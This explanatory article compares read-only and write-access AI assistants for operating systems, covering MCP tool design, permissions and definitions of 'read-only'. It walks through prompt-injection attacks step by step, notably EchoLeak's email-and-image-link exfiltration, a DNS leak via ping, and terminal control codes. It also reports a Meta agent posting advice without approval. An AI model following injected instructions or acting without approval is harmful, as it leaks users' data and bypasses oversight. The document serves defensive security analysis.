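# Read-only and write-access AI assistants in operating systems

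## How an assistant reads from and acts on an operating system

An operating system, such as Windows or a version of Linux, is the software that manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs. An AI assistant for an operating system lets a person ask about the machine in ordinary language. For example, when the person types that the disk is full or that the laptop starts slowly, the assistant looks at logs and settings before it answers.

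People disagree about whether the assistant should then repair the fault itself or explain it and leave the repair to the person. A *read-only assistant* has tools that can inspect the machine but are meant not to change it. An assistant with *write access* has permission to change files, settings or other parts of the machine's state.

Brian Smith, a product manager at Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, argues that assistants should be allowed to act, because finding the cause of a fault often means restarting something or adjusting a setting to see what happens. A reader of *Talk to your Fedora system with the Linux MCP Server!*, a 2025 Fedora Magazine article about a read-only assistant, worried that after a command that damaged the system, it would be "a little difficult to ask again". Jon Seager, in Canonical's *The future of AI in Ubuntu* (2026), imagines people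 asking their Linux machine to troubleshoot its Wi-Fi. Seager wants any such agent to work under the controls that well-run production systems already have, including a clear separation between observation and action. Some of the Ubuntu users who replied wanted no AI in their operating system.

### The machine and the model

Every program runs under a *user account*, and the account largely determines which files the program may read or change. *Administrator rights* lift most of those limits. On Linux, the `root` account has these rights, and `sudo` lets an ordinary user run a single command with them.

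A *package* is software bundled so that the system can install, update or remove it as a unit. A *configuration file* holds a program's settings, usually as plain text. A *service* is a program that runs in the background. On many Linux machines, a service named NetworkManager manages Wi-Fi, and its configuration files are in `/etc/NetworkManager`. A *shell* is a program that runs text commands with whatever rights the account has. A one-line command can list a directory or erase it.

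A *language model* is a program that takes in text and produces text, having learned to do so from a very large body of writing. It cannot read from or act on a computer by itself. It does so through *tool calls*, which are structured requests that give a tool's name and some arguments and are carried out by ordinary software. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. In *command execution*, the tool is a shell and the argument is whatever command the model has written.

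The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common standard that lets an AI client, the program the user types into, discover and call tools offered by another program, the server. The server can be a small program on the same laptop. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and, as Red Hat notes, donated it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025.

In security, *prompt injection* is text in a file, log, web page or screen that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. It can occur even when an assistant is diagnosing a Wi-Fi fault, because logs can contain the names of wireless networks, which strangers may have chosen. *Least privilege* is the security rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs.

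### One request, two assistants

For the Fedora Magazine article, Máirín Duffy told a read-only assistant something close to "my Wi-Fi keeps dropping" on a ThinkPad laptop running Fedora, a free version of Linux. The assistant combined a client program named Goose, tools from Red Hat's linux-mcp-server, and gpt-oss:20b, a small model that Duffy ran locally.

Before the model does anything, the client must find out which tools exist. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, it sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back each tool's name, a plain-language description, and the arguments the tool takes. The client then passes these descriptions to the model along with the person's message, such as a complaint about the Wi-Fi. OpenAI's *Function calling* says that, for OpenAI's models, the descriptions go into the system message, which holds the standing instructions that precede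 the conversation, in a syntax the model saw in training. The model therefore receives about a page of text that ends with the person's message.

It emits text too. A request for recent errors in the system log might look like this:

```
{"name": "get_journal_logs",
 "arguments": {"lines": 200, "priority": "err", "since": "1 hour ago"}}
```

The client recognises this as a tool call and forwards it to the server. There a few lines of ordinary code, which Duffy quoted in the comments under the article, assemble the real command. The code starts from the fixed program name `journalctl`, the standard Linux log reader, and adds the values from the request:

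```
journalctl -n 200 --no-pager -p err --since "1 hour ago"
```

The server runs that command. The model can change the number of lines or the starting time, but it can't supply its own command because the tool has no field for one.

Red Hat's *Using the MCP server for RHEL to enable AI assistants* describes a server that connects to the target machine over SSH, the usual way to log in to another computer, using the user's own account and subject to the same restrictions. In its instructions, the administrator creates a separate account without root powers for this purpose. Reading also requires permission, so if the account isn't allowed to open the system log, the model has to work from an error or a partial log.

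The output goes back to the client, which adds it to the conversation and sends the whole text to the model again. In Duffy's run, this loop repeated several times. The model called tools to read system and hardware information, the network interfaces, the journal, the status of two services and a log file. It then stopped calling tools and wrote that the wireless card's driver was repeatedly failing to queue a buffer for incoming data, and that the connection dropped each time. Duffy confirmed that this was the problem the test was meant to find.

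The proposed repairs were much worse. The model recommended `apt`, the package tool of Debian and Ubuntu, which Fedora does not use to install software. One reader searched the Linux source code for the driver options in the answer and could not find them. OSnews called the solutions "utterly wrong" and doubted that the assistant saved any time. Duffy replied that the diagnosis had been enough, because until then it was unclear whether the laptop or the router was at fault. Duffy added that larger hosted models give better results but would have meant sending private system data to a cloud provider. The bad commands did no harm to the laptop because the assistant only displayed them, and the user did not have to run them.

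A faulty driver rarely has a one-line repair, so for the assistant with write access it helps to take a simpler cause of the same complaint. Wi-Fi cards can save power by sleeping between transmissions, and some connections become unstable as a result. The Ubuntu user Pjotr12345, in *Network Manager sets powersave on by default*, reported that many people on support forums had this trouble and that turning the feature off helped at once. The bug report gives the remedy as a single command:

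```
sudo sed -i 's/3/2/' /etc/NetworkManager/conf.d/default-wifi-powersave-on.conf
```

This uses administrator rights to change a 3 (power saving on) to a 2 (off) in one configuration file. NetworkManager then has to load the new setting, which it does when restarted.

A read-only assistant and one with write access can behave identically until they have diagnosed the problem. Given the same request, they can make the same kind of tool calls and get the same log lines back. They differ once the model produces a command that would change the machine. The read-only assistant has no tool that accepts such a command, so it puts the command in its final answer, the loop ends, and a person decides whether to type it. The assistant with write access puts the command, which may be identical, in another tool call. Software then runs it, and the loop continues with the result.

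On linux-mcp-server the difference comes down to one setting. RHEL Lightspeed's *Guarded Command Execution*, the documentation of an experimental feature, gives it three values: `fixed` offers only read-only tools with set functions, `run_script` offers tools that take a script written by the model, and `both` offers everything. With scripts switched on, the Wi-Fi repair would go like this:

1. The model sends the script to a tool named `validate_script`, with a description of it in plain words.
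2. A separate model, the gatekeeper, checks that the script matches the description, keeps to a fixed policy and contains nothing malicious.
3. The model calls a second tool to run the script. RHEL Lightspeed's *Script Execution* shows that the basic version of this tool takes a token from the validation step in place of a script, so what runs is the script that went through the check.
4. Because the script modifies the system, the client shows an *approval prompt*, a pause in which a person must allow or refuse the action.
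5. The server runs the script on the target machine, where possible inside a *sandbox*, an enforced boundary on what the process can reach.

The output then returns to the model, which can read the log again to see whether the drops have stopped.

Smith's demonstration for Red Hat shows the same parting within a single conversation, on a different fault. Users could not create files in a directory although the disk had 9.7 GB free. The fixed disk tool confirmed the free space but did not report inodes, the records of which a filesystem needs one per file. The model therefore wrote a short command of its own, `df -i`, and found all 12.6 million of them in use. That command only read. Smith then asked for the share of the disk that inodes may occupy to go up by five percentage points, and named the program to use. This time the model's validation request had its read-only option set to false,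 and the client waited for a click on "Allow" before anything ran. An assistant with write access thus spends much of its time reading, and the boundary can fall between one call and the next. (How far anyone can rely on a "read-only" label is a separate matter, and a harder one.)

### Where the permission sits

A model has no direct access to a machine. It can only request actions, which separate software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Anthropic publishes ready-made tool definitions for running shell commands and editing files, and has trained its models on them, but the developer's application still runs the commands and edits the files. A few tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, also in software separate from the model. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog shows that in the current version of MCP, a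 complete tool call is a short block of text with a method, a tool name and some arguments. This text has no effect unless a program acts on it.

An assistant's permissions belong to the program that acts on the model's text, and to the account under which that program runs. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the runtime. Its parts include a parser that reads the model's reply, a dispatcher that selects the tool, and a permission gate that checks whether the call may proceed. In the agents studied, which people install on their own machines, every part runs with the full privileges of the user who started the agent, so a faulty part has access to that user's files and stored passwords. Good behaviour by the model does not make up for such a fault. For example, the paper points out that a refusal gives no protection if the parser strips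 it out before the next stage.

In practice, write access requires both a tool that can make the change and an account with permission to make it. In the Wi-Fi repair, suppose the assistant has a tool that runs scripts but uses the separate, non-root account from Red Hat's instructions. The `sed` command fails because root owns the configuration file and the account has no permission to use `sudo`.

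NetworkManager's command-line program can also turn off power saving, by sending a request to the NetworkManager service. Whether the request is allowed depends on Polkit, the Linux component that controls which users may request privileged operations. A comparison on the blog Developer's notes found that Ubuntu 24.04 has a rule letting members of two user groups modify network connections without a password, while AlmaLinux 10 has no such rule and required a password every time. The same assistant, using the same model and running under the account of a user in one of those groups, could therefore change the setting on Ubuntu but get a password prompt on AlmaLinux.

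Security engineers have another reason to put the limits outside the model. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, observe that a model can give different outputs for the same prompt, so training it never to do something provides only a statistical guarantee. If a check refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows, whereas an ordinary file permission gives the same result each time.

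Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because it assumes that someone knows in advance what a program is for, and an agent's task is known only once the user has typed it. To repair a Wi-Fi connection, for example, an agent might need permission only to change one setting in one file and restart one service. An administrator could write that rule, but would have to do so before anyone knew that the Wi-Fi would fail, or why. In practice, the choice is often between an account with too few permissions for the repair and one with far more than it needs.

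Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends mainly on four properties. Reliability is how often the assistant does the right thing and how serious its mistakes are. Reversibility is whether someone can restore the machine to its earlier state. Auditability is whether a record shows what happened, when, and under which identity. Reproducibility is whether repeating the same instructions produces the same machine state.

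## What "read-only" means, and where the boundary is unclear

All four of these properties concern changes to the machine, so any comparison of the two kinds of assistant depends on what counts as a change. Vendors use "read-only" in at least four senses and rarely specify which they mean:

- *Fixed tool list*: none of the tools that the model can call changes anything.
- *Command screening*: the model writes its own commands, and software classifies each one as harmless before running it.
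- *File protection*: the operating system refuses to write to files, either because an administrator has mounted the filesystem (attached it to the system) for reading only or because the account lacks permission.
- *No change at all*: no state alters anywhere, on this machine or any other.

Command screening gives a weaker guarantee than a fixed tool list. A person can check every tool on a fixed list once, before the assistant runs, but screening software must correctly classify an unlimited variety of commands from their text. For files, file protection is stronger than screening because the operating system blocks the write however the command is worded. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, describes both kinds of control in one product. Claude Code checks its permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs, while the kernel, the core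 of the operating system, enforces the sandbox on each shell command and every process the command starts.

But file protection covers only files. In the Wi-Fi repair, an assistant that can't edit NetworkManager's configuration file may still be able to change the setting through the NetworkManager service. A fixed tool list with no tool for network settings would prevent this. However, a fault in one of the fixed tools could damage a file that file protection would have saved, so neither guarantee includes the other.

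"No change at all" is stricter than the other three meanings, and no working assistant meets it. For example, logging in to a server over SSH normally adds an entry to the server's log before the assistant has read anything.

### The original design of linux-mcp-server

Red Hat built the first release of linux-mcp-server around a fixed list of tools that read system information, services, processes, logs, network connections and storage. In its announcement, Red Hat said that the server gives the model no open shell and that the company's developers had vetted the commands in advance.

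Each tool's parameters limit how the model can use it. In the source code of RHEL Lightspeed's *Log Tools*, `get_journal_logs`, which reads the system log, accepts a line count between 1 and 10,000 and one of six message sources. These limits matter because `journalctl` can delete old logs as well as read them, and the tool has no field for the deletion options.

A second tool, `read_log_file`, opens only files whose full paths the administrator has listed in the `LINUX_MCP_ALLOWED_LOG_PATHS` setting. The code requires an exact match, so listing a directory does not give access to the files inside it. If the setting is empty, the tool refuses every request. The allowlist does not restrict any other tool, including the journal tool and Read File. In Red Hat's demonstration, the model used Read File to find out why a web server was failing.

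Otherwise, the server is limited by the permissions of the account it uses over SSH. If that account has only the minimum privileges, as RHEL Lightspeed's *Security Best Practices* recommends, some tools return less information, because a complete list of network connections and certain hardware details may need root. The guide suggests adding the account to two groups that can read logs. The account can still write to its home directory and to temporary folders, as an ordinary Linux user can, so it isn't read-only in the sense of file protection. The fixed tools give the model no way to use that permission.

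In the source code, each log tool has an annotation, `readOnlyHint`, that marks it as read-only for the client program. The programmer supplies this label, and it does not restrict what the code can do, so it does not prove that the tool only reads. A tool can also have conflicting labels. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, always asks for approval when a tool has a "destructive" label, even if the tool also has a read-only one.

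A description of a whole product can mislead too. Red Hat's manual lists "All tools are strictly read-only" among the server's features, but this is true only of the default settings. According to the same chapter, an administrator can enable a read/write mode.

A fixed tool list also fails if one tool on it is general enough to replace the missing ones. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials, and identifies which ones three coding agents could cause in various modes. OpenCode, an open-source agent, has a Plan mode that blocks its ordinary file-editing tool but keeps the shell. In this mode, it could cause the same 537 outcomes as in its normal mode. Google's Gemini CLI has a Plan mode that removes the shell, and in this mode the number fell from 552 to 76.

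### Five hard cases

The same operation often counts as read-only under some of the four meanings but not others. The table applies each meaning to five operations that an assistant might carry out during a diagnosis.

| Operation | Fixed tool list | Command screening | File protection | No change at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file search with a delete option | Not read-only | Not read-only, if the screen examines options | Read-only: the deletion fails | Not read-only |
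| A Git command that starts another program | Read-only only if the tool prevents this | May pass as read-only by mistake | Read-only for files; other effects remain possible | Depends on the other program |
| A status query that updates a cache | Read-only by usual practice | Read-only | Read-only: the cache stays as it was | Not read-only |
| Opening a file on another computer | Read-only | Read-only, unless the screen looks for network paths | Read-only | Not read-only: the other computer receives data |
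| A disk survey on a busy server | Read-only | Read-only | Read-only | Not read-only: the load on the server changes |

The program `find` searches directories for files, but its `-delete` option deletes whatever it finds. A filter that checked only the program's name would allow the deletion. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code treats `find` as read-only and normally runs it without asking, but asks for approval if the command includes an option that deletes files, writes files or runs other commands.

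An unquoted wildcard can also get past a screen that checks a command's text. When a command contains `*`, the shell replaces it with the names of the files in the directory, and one of those files could be named `-delete`. The shell would then run a different command from the one the screen approved. Claude Code also asks for approval when it cannot fully parse a command, which is a sensible default but doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a rule on command text "isn't a security boundary around the program", since the same program can start in a form that the rule doesn't match.

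Chen and colleagues confirmed the problem in Codex, which recognises commands that force a deletion and, in its two modes with review, requires approval for them. They found that the same deletion could reach the shell by other routes without that check. Inside the project folder, the deletion went ahead without approval. Outside the folder, the sandbox still blocked it, however the command was worded. The researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI in September 2026.

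### Why Git needs more than a filter

Git, the standard program for tracking versions of files, is a harder case because the danger may lie outside the command. A Git project can contain *hooks*, scripts that Git runs automatically at certain points, and its settings can name other programs for comparing files or supplying passwords. A command that looks harmless can therefore run code that a stranger put in the project. For this reason, Claude Code asks for approval when one command changes to a different directory and then runs Git, although it would allow each part separately.

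In *Agent libOS*, which describes an experimental runtime for agents, Zhang (2026) uses Git to argue that checking command text is insufficient. Git accepts a very large range of options, settings and ways to name a remote server. A model that may choose the arguments freely can indirectly select a program to run or a place to send data, even when a filter blocks the obvious option. A longer list of forbidden options would block more of these routes, but its maintainers would have to anticipate every combination.

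Zhang's runtime replaces free-form commands with *typed operations*. The model chooses an operation, such as inspecting a change or creating a branch, and fills in fields that each accept one kind of value. Ordinary code then builds the Git command. No operation accepts arbitrary arguments, changes Git's settings or takes a new web address, and all of them apply to one repository that the administrator fixed in advance. The code also passes file names in a form that prevents Git from reading them as options, even when a file is named `-delete`.

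Git can start other programs, so the runtime disables hooks and external comparison programs, among others, and refuses to continue if the project's active settings call for certain helpers or filters. To change the repository, the caller must also supply a token from an earlier read. The token is tied to the repository's state at the time of that read, and the code checks it again just before acting. If another program has changed the files in the meantime, the operation stops.

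This extends the principle behind linux-mcp-server's fixed tools to a program that has to write as well as read. Zhang's tests of the full runtime covered 33 tasks, with Git among the subjects, and recorded no unauthorised effects out of a possible 119. The tasks followed prepared plans, so they are better evidence that the checks work as designed than of what a determined attacker could find. Zhang also notes that typed operations are not an operating-system sandbox. If the agent has separate permission to run a general-purpose program, that program can start Git with all the user's rights.

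### Reading has effects of its own

Even a Git command that seems read-only may write to the disk. `git status` reports which files have changed, but according to Git's manual, it also refreshes a cache, called the index, and saves the result so that later commands don't have to repeat the work. While saving, it holds a lock that can cause other processes to fail. An assistant that checks a project's status in the background could therefore interrupt a developer's work, even if it changes none of the developer's files. The manual recommends the `--no-optional-locks` option for scripts that run `git status` in the background. Woodruff (2025), in *describe and diff*, proposed supporting the same option in two other Git commands that people use for reading.

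Some writing is desirable even for a read-only assistant, because a strict ban on all changes would remove the record of what the assistant had looked at. RHEL Lightspeed's *Linux MCP Server* describes an audit logger in linux-mcp-server, and the container setup in Red Hat's manual allows for it by leaving the server's log directory writable, while making the SSH key read-only. It makes sense to permit such writes by name and keep them in a known place.

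A network read can do harm without changing the local machine. On Windows, a path such as `\\server\share\file` refers to another computer, and opening it can send the user's Windows credentials there. Claude Code asks for approval before running a command that contains such a path. File protection doesn't prevent this kind of disclosure, which needs its own limits. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a Codex permission profile combines rules about which files a command may read or write with separate rules about which network destinations it may reach.

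The last case is the load that read-only commands put on a system. To find out what is filling a disk, `du` must visit every file below its starting directory, and on a busy server it competes with the programs the server exists to run. RHEL Lightspeed describes its fixed tools as safe for production systems "where you need answers without risk". That claim is too strong, because although the 10,000-line ceiling on log requests limits the work of two tools, permission to read does not by itself restrict processor time or memory. Agent libOS sets budgets separately from permissions, so a command needs both permission to run and enough remaining budget for the time and memory it uses.

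### Protected files and changeable state

Mounting a disk read-only can still modify it. When a user noticed this, the Linux kernel developer Dave Chinner replied that it was expected (*Re: Modification of block device by R/O mount*, 2024). A read-only mount stops users from changing the contents, but the filesystem may still write to the disk, for instance to complete its recovery after a crash. The manual for the `mount` command, quoted in the thread *Re: filesystem damage* (2025), gives ways to prevent this, including setting the device itself to read-only. The difference is unimportant for most Wi-Fi faults, but it matters a good deal to someone who is examining a damaged disk and needs to preserve it as it was.

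A wider gap concerns state that isn't in files. Chen and colleagues found it in the Guardian, a second model that Codex can use to review the main agent's requests for additional access. The Guardian can run its own commands while investigating, and Codex gives it a permission profile configured as read-only. Of the 599 outcomes, the Guardian could cause 134 without anyone else's approval. Of these, 104 were ordinary reads, but 27 were changes to state.

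Eighteen of the changes affected the settings of a shell that was already open, and six affected a terminal. These are minor, and most would disappear when the session ended. The remaining three forced a file's pending data onto the disk, removed a block of memory that programs can share, and cancelled uncommitted changes in a database. The last is the most serious because the uncommitted changes could be somebody's work. The Guardian didn't need a new network connection to cancel them because the test began with one already open.

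Ordinary attempts to write or delete files remained blocked. In two further cases, where the process started with administrator rights that included control over mounts, even the file protection failed.

The audit covered one version of Codex, from August 2026, in environments the researchers had prepared. It showed what was possible but did not estimate how often a model would do it. It also did not find the same gap in the read-only mode that people can select for Codex's main agent. According to OpenAI, the agent in that mode can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. Still, the result shows that "read-only" on a permission profile may refer only to the filesystem.

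### A working definition

An assistant is read-only on a given machine if no tool call it can make under its account can change that machine's files, packages, settings, services, user accounts or database contents, or any running process other than the assistant's own. The log entries and caches that reading ordinarily produces do not count as changes. The definition does not cover data sent over the network or load on the machine, so an administrator who cares about either must limit it separately.

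By this definition, linux-mcp-server is read-only with its default tools, if their code works as its developers intended. It is no longer read-only once an administrator enables scripts that can modify the system. Claude Code is not read-only, despite its list of harmless commands, because it can run other commands with approval. The Guardian's profile is not read-only either, because of the database.

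## The case for read-only assistants and what they leave exposed

The argument for denying an assistant write access is that lasting damage to a machine requires a change in its state, which a read-only assistant cannot make, so its mistakes seem to waste only the user's time. Duffy's Wi-Fi test fits this argument well, since the model's bad repairs left the laptop no worse off.

Red Hat said it had limited its first release, a preview, to reading so that people could explore the new capabilities "in a safer manner". In the same announcement, it said it was starting with read-only analysis and planned to expand to other uses.

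Bluefin, a Linux desktop based on Fedora, offers the same diagnostic tools under the name "Ask Bluefin". The feature is in early testing and has no menu entry yet, so users install linux-mcp-server and Goose themselves and connect them to a hosted or local model. Bluefin's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the assistant can help newcomers learn Linux without searching the internet and help experienced users diagnose problems. It doesn't explain why the tools only diagnose, but the system's design may be part of the reason. Bluefin discourages users from changing the core system or its packages directly, and an assistant that installed packages to fix a fault would work against that.

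The argument draws a conclusion about the user from premises about the machine, so it has to assume that nothing serious can happen to the user unless the machine changes. That assumption is false, since someone can copy a private letter and leave the original intact. This harm can also be harder to undo than a deletion, because a backup can restore a lost file but cannot delete a copy from a stranger's server. If the copied file holds a password, the thief may be able to log in and change the machine, even though the assistant never wrote anything.

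Data can be disclosed without an attacker. With a hosted model, the provider receives whatever the diagnostic tools return. Bluefin's bug-reporting command removes sensitive data on the user's own machine and shows the user the result before submission, but Bluefin's setup instructions for the assistant include no such step.

### EchoLeak and its successors

The best-documented leak of this kind involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant rather than part of an operating system. It answers an employee's questions using the emails and files that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could obtain this material by sending the employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

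Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*. To get past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts, the attacker worded the instructions as an ordinary business request to the human recipient, for example to compile confidential project files. The email also told the reader not to mention it in any reply. It had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a normal work question. Copilot then searched for relevant material, retrieved the attacker's email along with genuine internal documents, and followed the email's instructions.

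Copilot couldn't send an email by itself, so the attack sent the data out through Copilot's answer. The instructions made Copilot include a web address with the confidential text attached to the end. Another filter removed ordinary links from answers, but it missed links whose address was on a separate line. The attacker presented the address as an image, which the chat window loads automatically, so the user didn't have to click anything. The window accepted images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, and the attacker used it to relay the request to their own server.

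The attack changed no files. Copilot searched and wrote an answer, and the chat window loaded a picture. The same attack could succeed against an assistant that meets the working definition of read-only, because that definition does not cover sending data over the network, which is left to separate limits.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and customers had to do nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot leak, from February 2024, in which invisible characters in a link carried data from the user's inbox. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and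 Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) warned that the technique might work on other assistants that retrieve documents. Researchers have kept finding new versions in Copilot itself. The Next Web reports two that needed one click: Reprompt, which affected the personal version of Copilot until January 2026, and SearchLeak, which affected the search feature for businesses. SearchLeak could expose login codes as well as emails and files, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). Microsoft rated it only medium severity because the user had to click. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, which combined malicious web addresses with false entries in Copilot's persistent memory.

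On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks that needed no click. An unread email was again enough, once a user's request led Copilot to retrieve it. According to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), the attacks could send data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. A strictly read-only assistant probably couldn't save files or run code, but it could still load an image. Microsoft had patched all three by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real-world attacks. They still concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, as quoted in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

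These demonstrations show that closing one route for stealing data has not been enough to prevent the next, but they don't measure how often criminals use such routes.

### Three conditions for a leak

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, has a simple account of why these attacks keep working. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions:

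- The assistant has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It can communicate externally in some way that could carry the data out.

When all three conditions hold, an attacker can trick the assistant into sending the data out. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails. It does not require the assistant to have permission to change files.

An assistant that diagnoses computer faults meets the first two conditions almost automatically, because system logs contain both private details and text that outsiders chose, such as network names. Whether it meets the third depends on whether it can send data out. None of linux-mcp-server's fixed tools can contact a web address of the model's choice. However, a client such as Goose can use tools from several servers at once, and Willison warns that MCP encourages people to combine them. A user might reasonably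 add a web tool to look up error messages. Both sets of tools would be read-only, but together they would meet all three conditions.

Some of the ways data can leave a computer are easy to miss. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code that used `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer responds, which Claude Code ran without asking for approval. Before `ping` can contact a computer by name, the machine has to look up the name, and that lookup can reach a server belonging to the name's owner. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read a secret key and send it out in such a lookup.

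Even an assistant's text output can leak data. In the Terminal DiLLMa attack, the model's answer contained control codes, which are characters that a terminal executes as commands instead of displaying. These codes could alter the user's clipboard or trigger a domain name lookup that sent data out. The software displaying an assistant's answers therefore needs to remove them, even if the assistant has no network tools.

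A tool for reading web pages also leaked data indirectly. Anthropic had restricted the web tool in its Claude chat service so that an attacker could not tell the model to visit an address containing the user's secrets, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already opened. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and told Claude to find the user's profile by following them. The sequence of page requests spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

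### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a version of Willison's account into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. It needs supervision, such as approval by a person.

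The last property covers both changing state and communicating externally, which are separate abilities in an operating-system assistant. A read-only assistant can't change state, but it may still be able to communicate externally, in which case it still has all three properties. Under Meta's rule, an assistant that reads private logs containing strangers' text would have to lose both abilities or have a person supervise it.

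Meta allows an agent to swap one property for another during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal systems. This order works poorly for troubleshooting, because the assistant usually has to read the log to find the error message it needs to search for. A person could instead check the message for private information and do the search.

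Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it covers harmful changes as well as data theft, while the three conditions cover only data theft. Writing in a forum as simonw (2025), Willison then pointed out that the rule allows an agent to combine untrusted input with the power to change state, though such an agent can do harm even without private data. This objection doesn't affect read-only assistants, but it makes the rule a weaker guide for assistants with write access.

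Whether such rules are still necessary depends on how well models now resist injection. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, according to Willison's article on the Rule of Two. By contrast, in tests by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic published in August 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in one mode of Claude Code. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that the mode could stop an attack through a malicious software package.

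It makes sense to limit how data can leave the system even when the model is hard to trick, because those limits still apply if the model is tricked. OpenAI does this in Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting from June 2026 that limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still affect the accuracy of answers in this mode.

### Recall and the cost of an index

An assistant can also create a risk by storing what it reads. Recall, a feature of Windows 11, takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that the user can later search for something they saw. It does not alter the programs or documents on the screen, but it has to keep the pictures.

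According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, the version of Recall that nearly launched in 2024 kept its database unencrypted, and any program on the machine could extract it. The database collected what had already appeared on the screen in one searchable place, possibly including messages that the sender had set to vanish. Much of this material would otherwise have disappeared or stayed in separate programs with their own protection.

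Microsoft withdrew Recall and rebuilt its security. The feature is now off by default, encrypts its data, and requires a face, fingerprint or PIN before opening it. A year after the relaunch, the researcher who had broken the original version extracted data from the new one, using an ordinary Windows login and without breaking the encryption. Microsoft replied that this was not a security bypass and that the feature was working as designed.

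That reply has some merit, since a program running under a user's account can generally read what the user can read. But the objection remains, because a malicious program would otherwise have to watch the screen for months to gather the history that Recall may already have stored.

Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers can run Recall, and its future is unsettled. In October, Huculak reported that Microsoft was testing an app that saves only what the user selects (*Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, 2026). In November, the German site FinanzNachrichten reported that Microsoft apparently planned to change Recall and then extend it to more users (*Windows 11*, 2026).

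The same problem can arise on a smaller scale in any assistant that indexes files in advance or saves its conversations. If the model has read a log containing a password, the saved conversation may hold a second copy of the password, perhaps in a folder with weaker protection. Deleting the log would not remove that copy.

### When the user runs the command

The other premise, that a read-only assistant cannot change the machine, is true of its tools, but the user can still act on its answers. In Red Hat's demonstration, the model ended with step-by-step instructions for repairing a web server. A user who pastes such commands into a terminal makes the change for the assistant.

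Pasting the assistant's command into a shell can be riskier than letting the assistant run it. The user often has administrator rights, while the account Red Hat recommends for the assistant does not. A pasted command also bypasses the safeguards on linux-mcp-server's script tools, because an ordinary shell runs what it receives.

Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because text in a log could lead the model to recommend a harmful command. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the less serious results of injection. That ranking may be fair for a travel assistant, but an operating-system assistant's response can be a command that the user will run as root. If the terminal processes control codes, the clipboard might hold a different command from the one the user read on the screen.

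An incident at Meta shows how advice alone can lead to harm. According to hackernoobtips (2026), an internal agent answered a question on a company forum in March 2026 without human approval. The advice was wrong, and as a result unauthorised employees had access to company and user data for about two hours. The agent wasn't read-only, since it could post to the forum, but an assistant that only answers questions could give the same bad advice.

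The protection users provide depends on how carefully they check commands. Anthropic published a test in August 2026, which Willison also describes, involving 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it.

That figure is for clicking on a prompt, not for pasting a command. Pasting takes more effort and leaves more time to read, so people may catch more mistakes. But the participants were developers, and someone who asks an assistant why the Wi-Fi keeps dropping may not know what a safe repair looks like. The test gives good reason to doubt that a human in the loop will notice a bad command, but it doesn't measure how often people paste one.

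The pause is still valuable for a user with enough knowledge, because it leaves time to check. In Duffy's test, such a check cast doubt on the driver options, which an assistant with write access might have tried at once.

Read-only access strongly protects against direct damage by the assistant to files, settings and services, but not against disclosure or bad advice. An administrator can reduce the risk of disclosure separately by using a local model, blocking the routes by which data could leave the machine, and avoiding a permanent index. Bad advice is harder to contain because the user needs administrator rights to repair the machine and can damage it with the same rights. One possible remedy is to let the assistant run the command itself, under controls that would not apply if the user pasted it, but this requires write access.

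## Kinds of write access and the case for granting them

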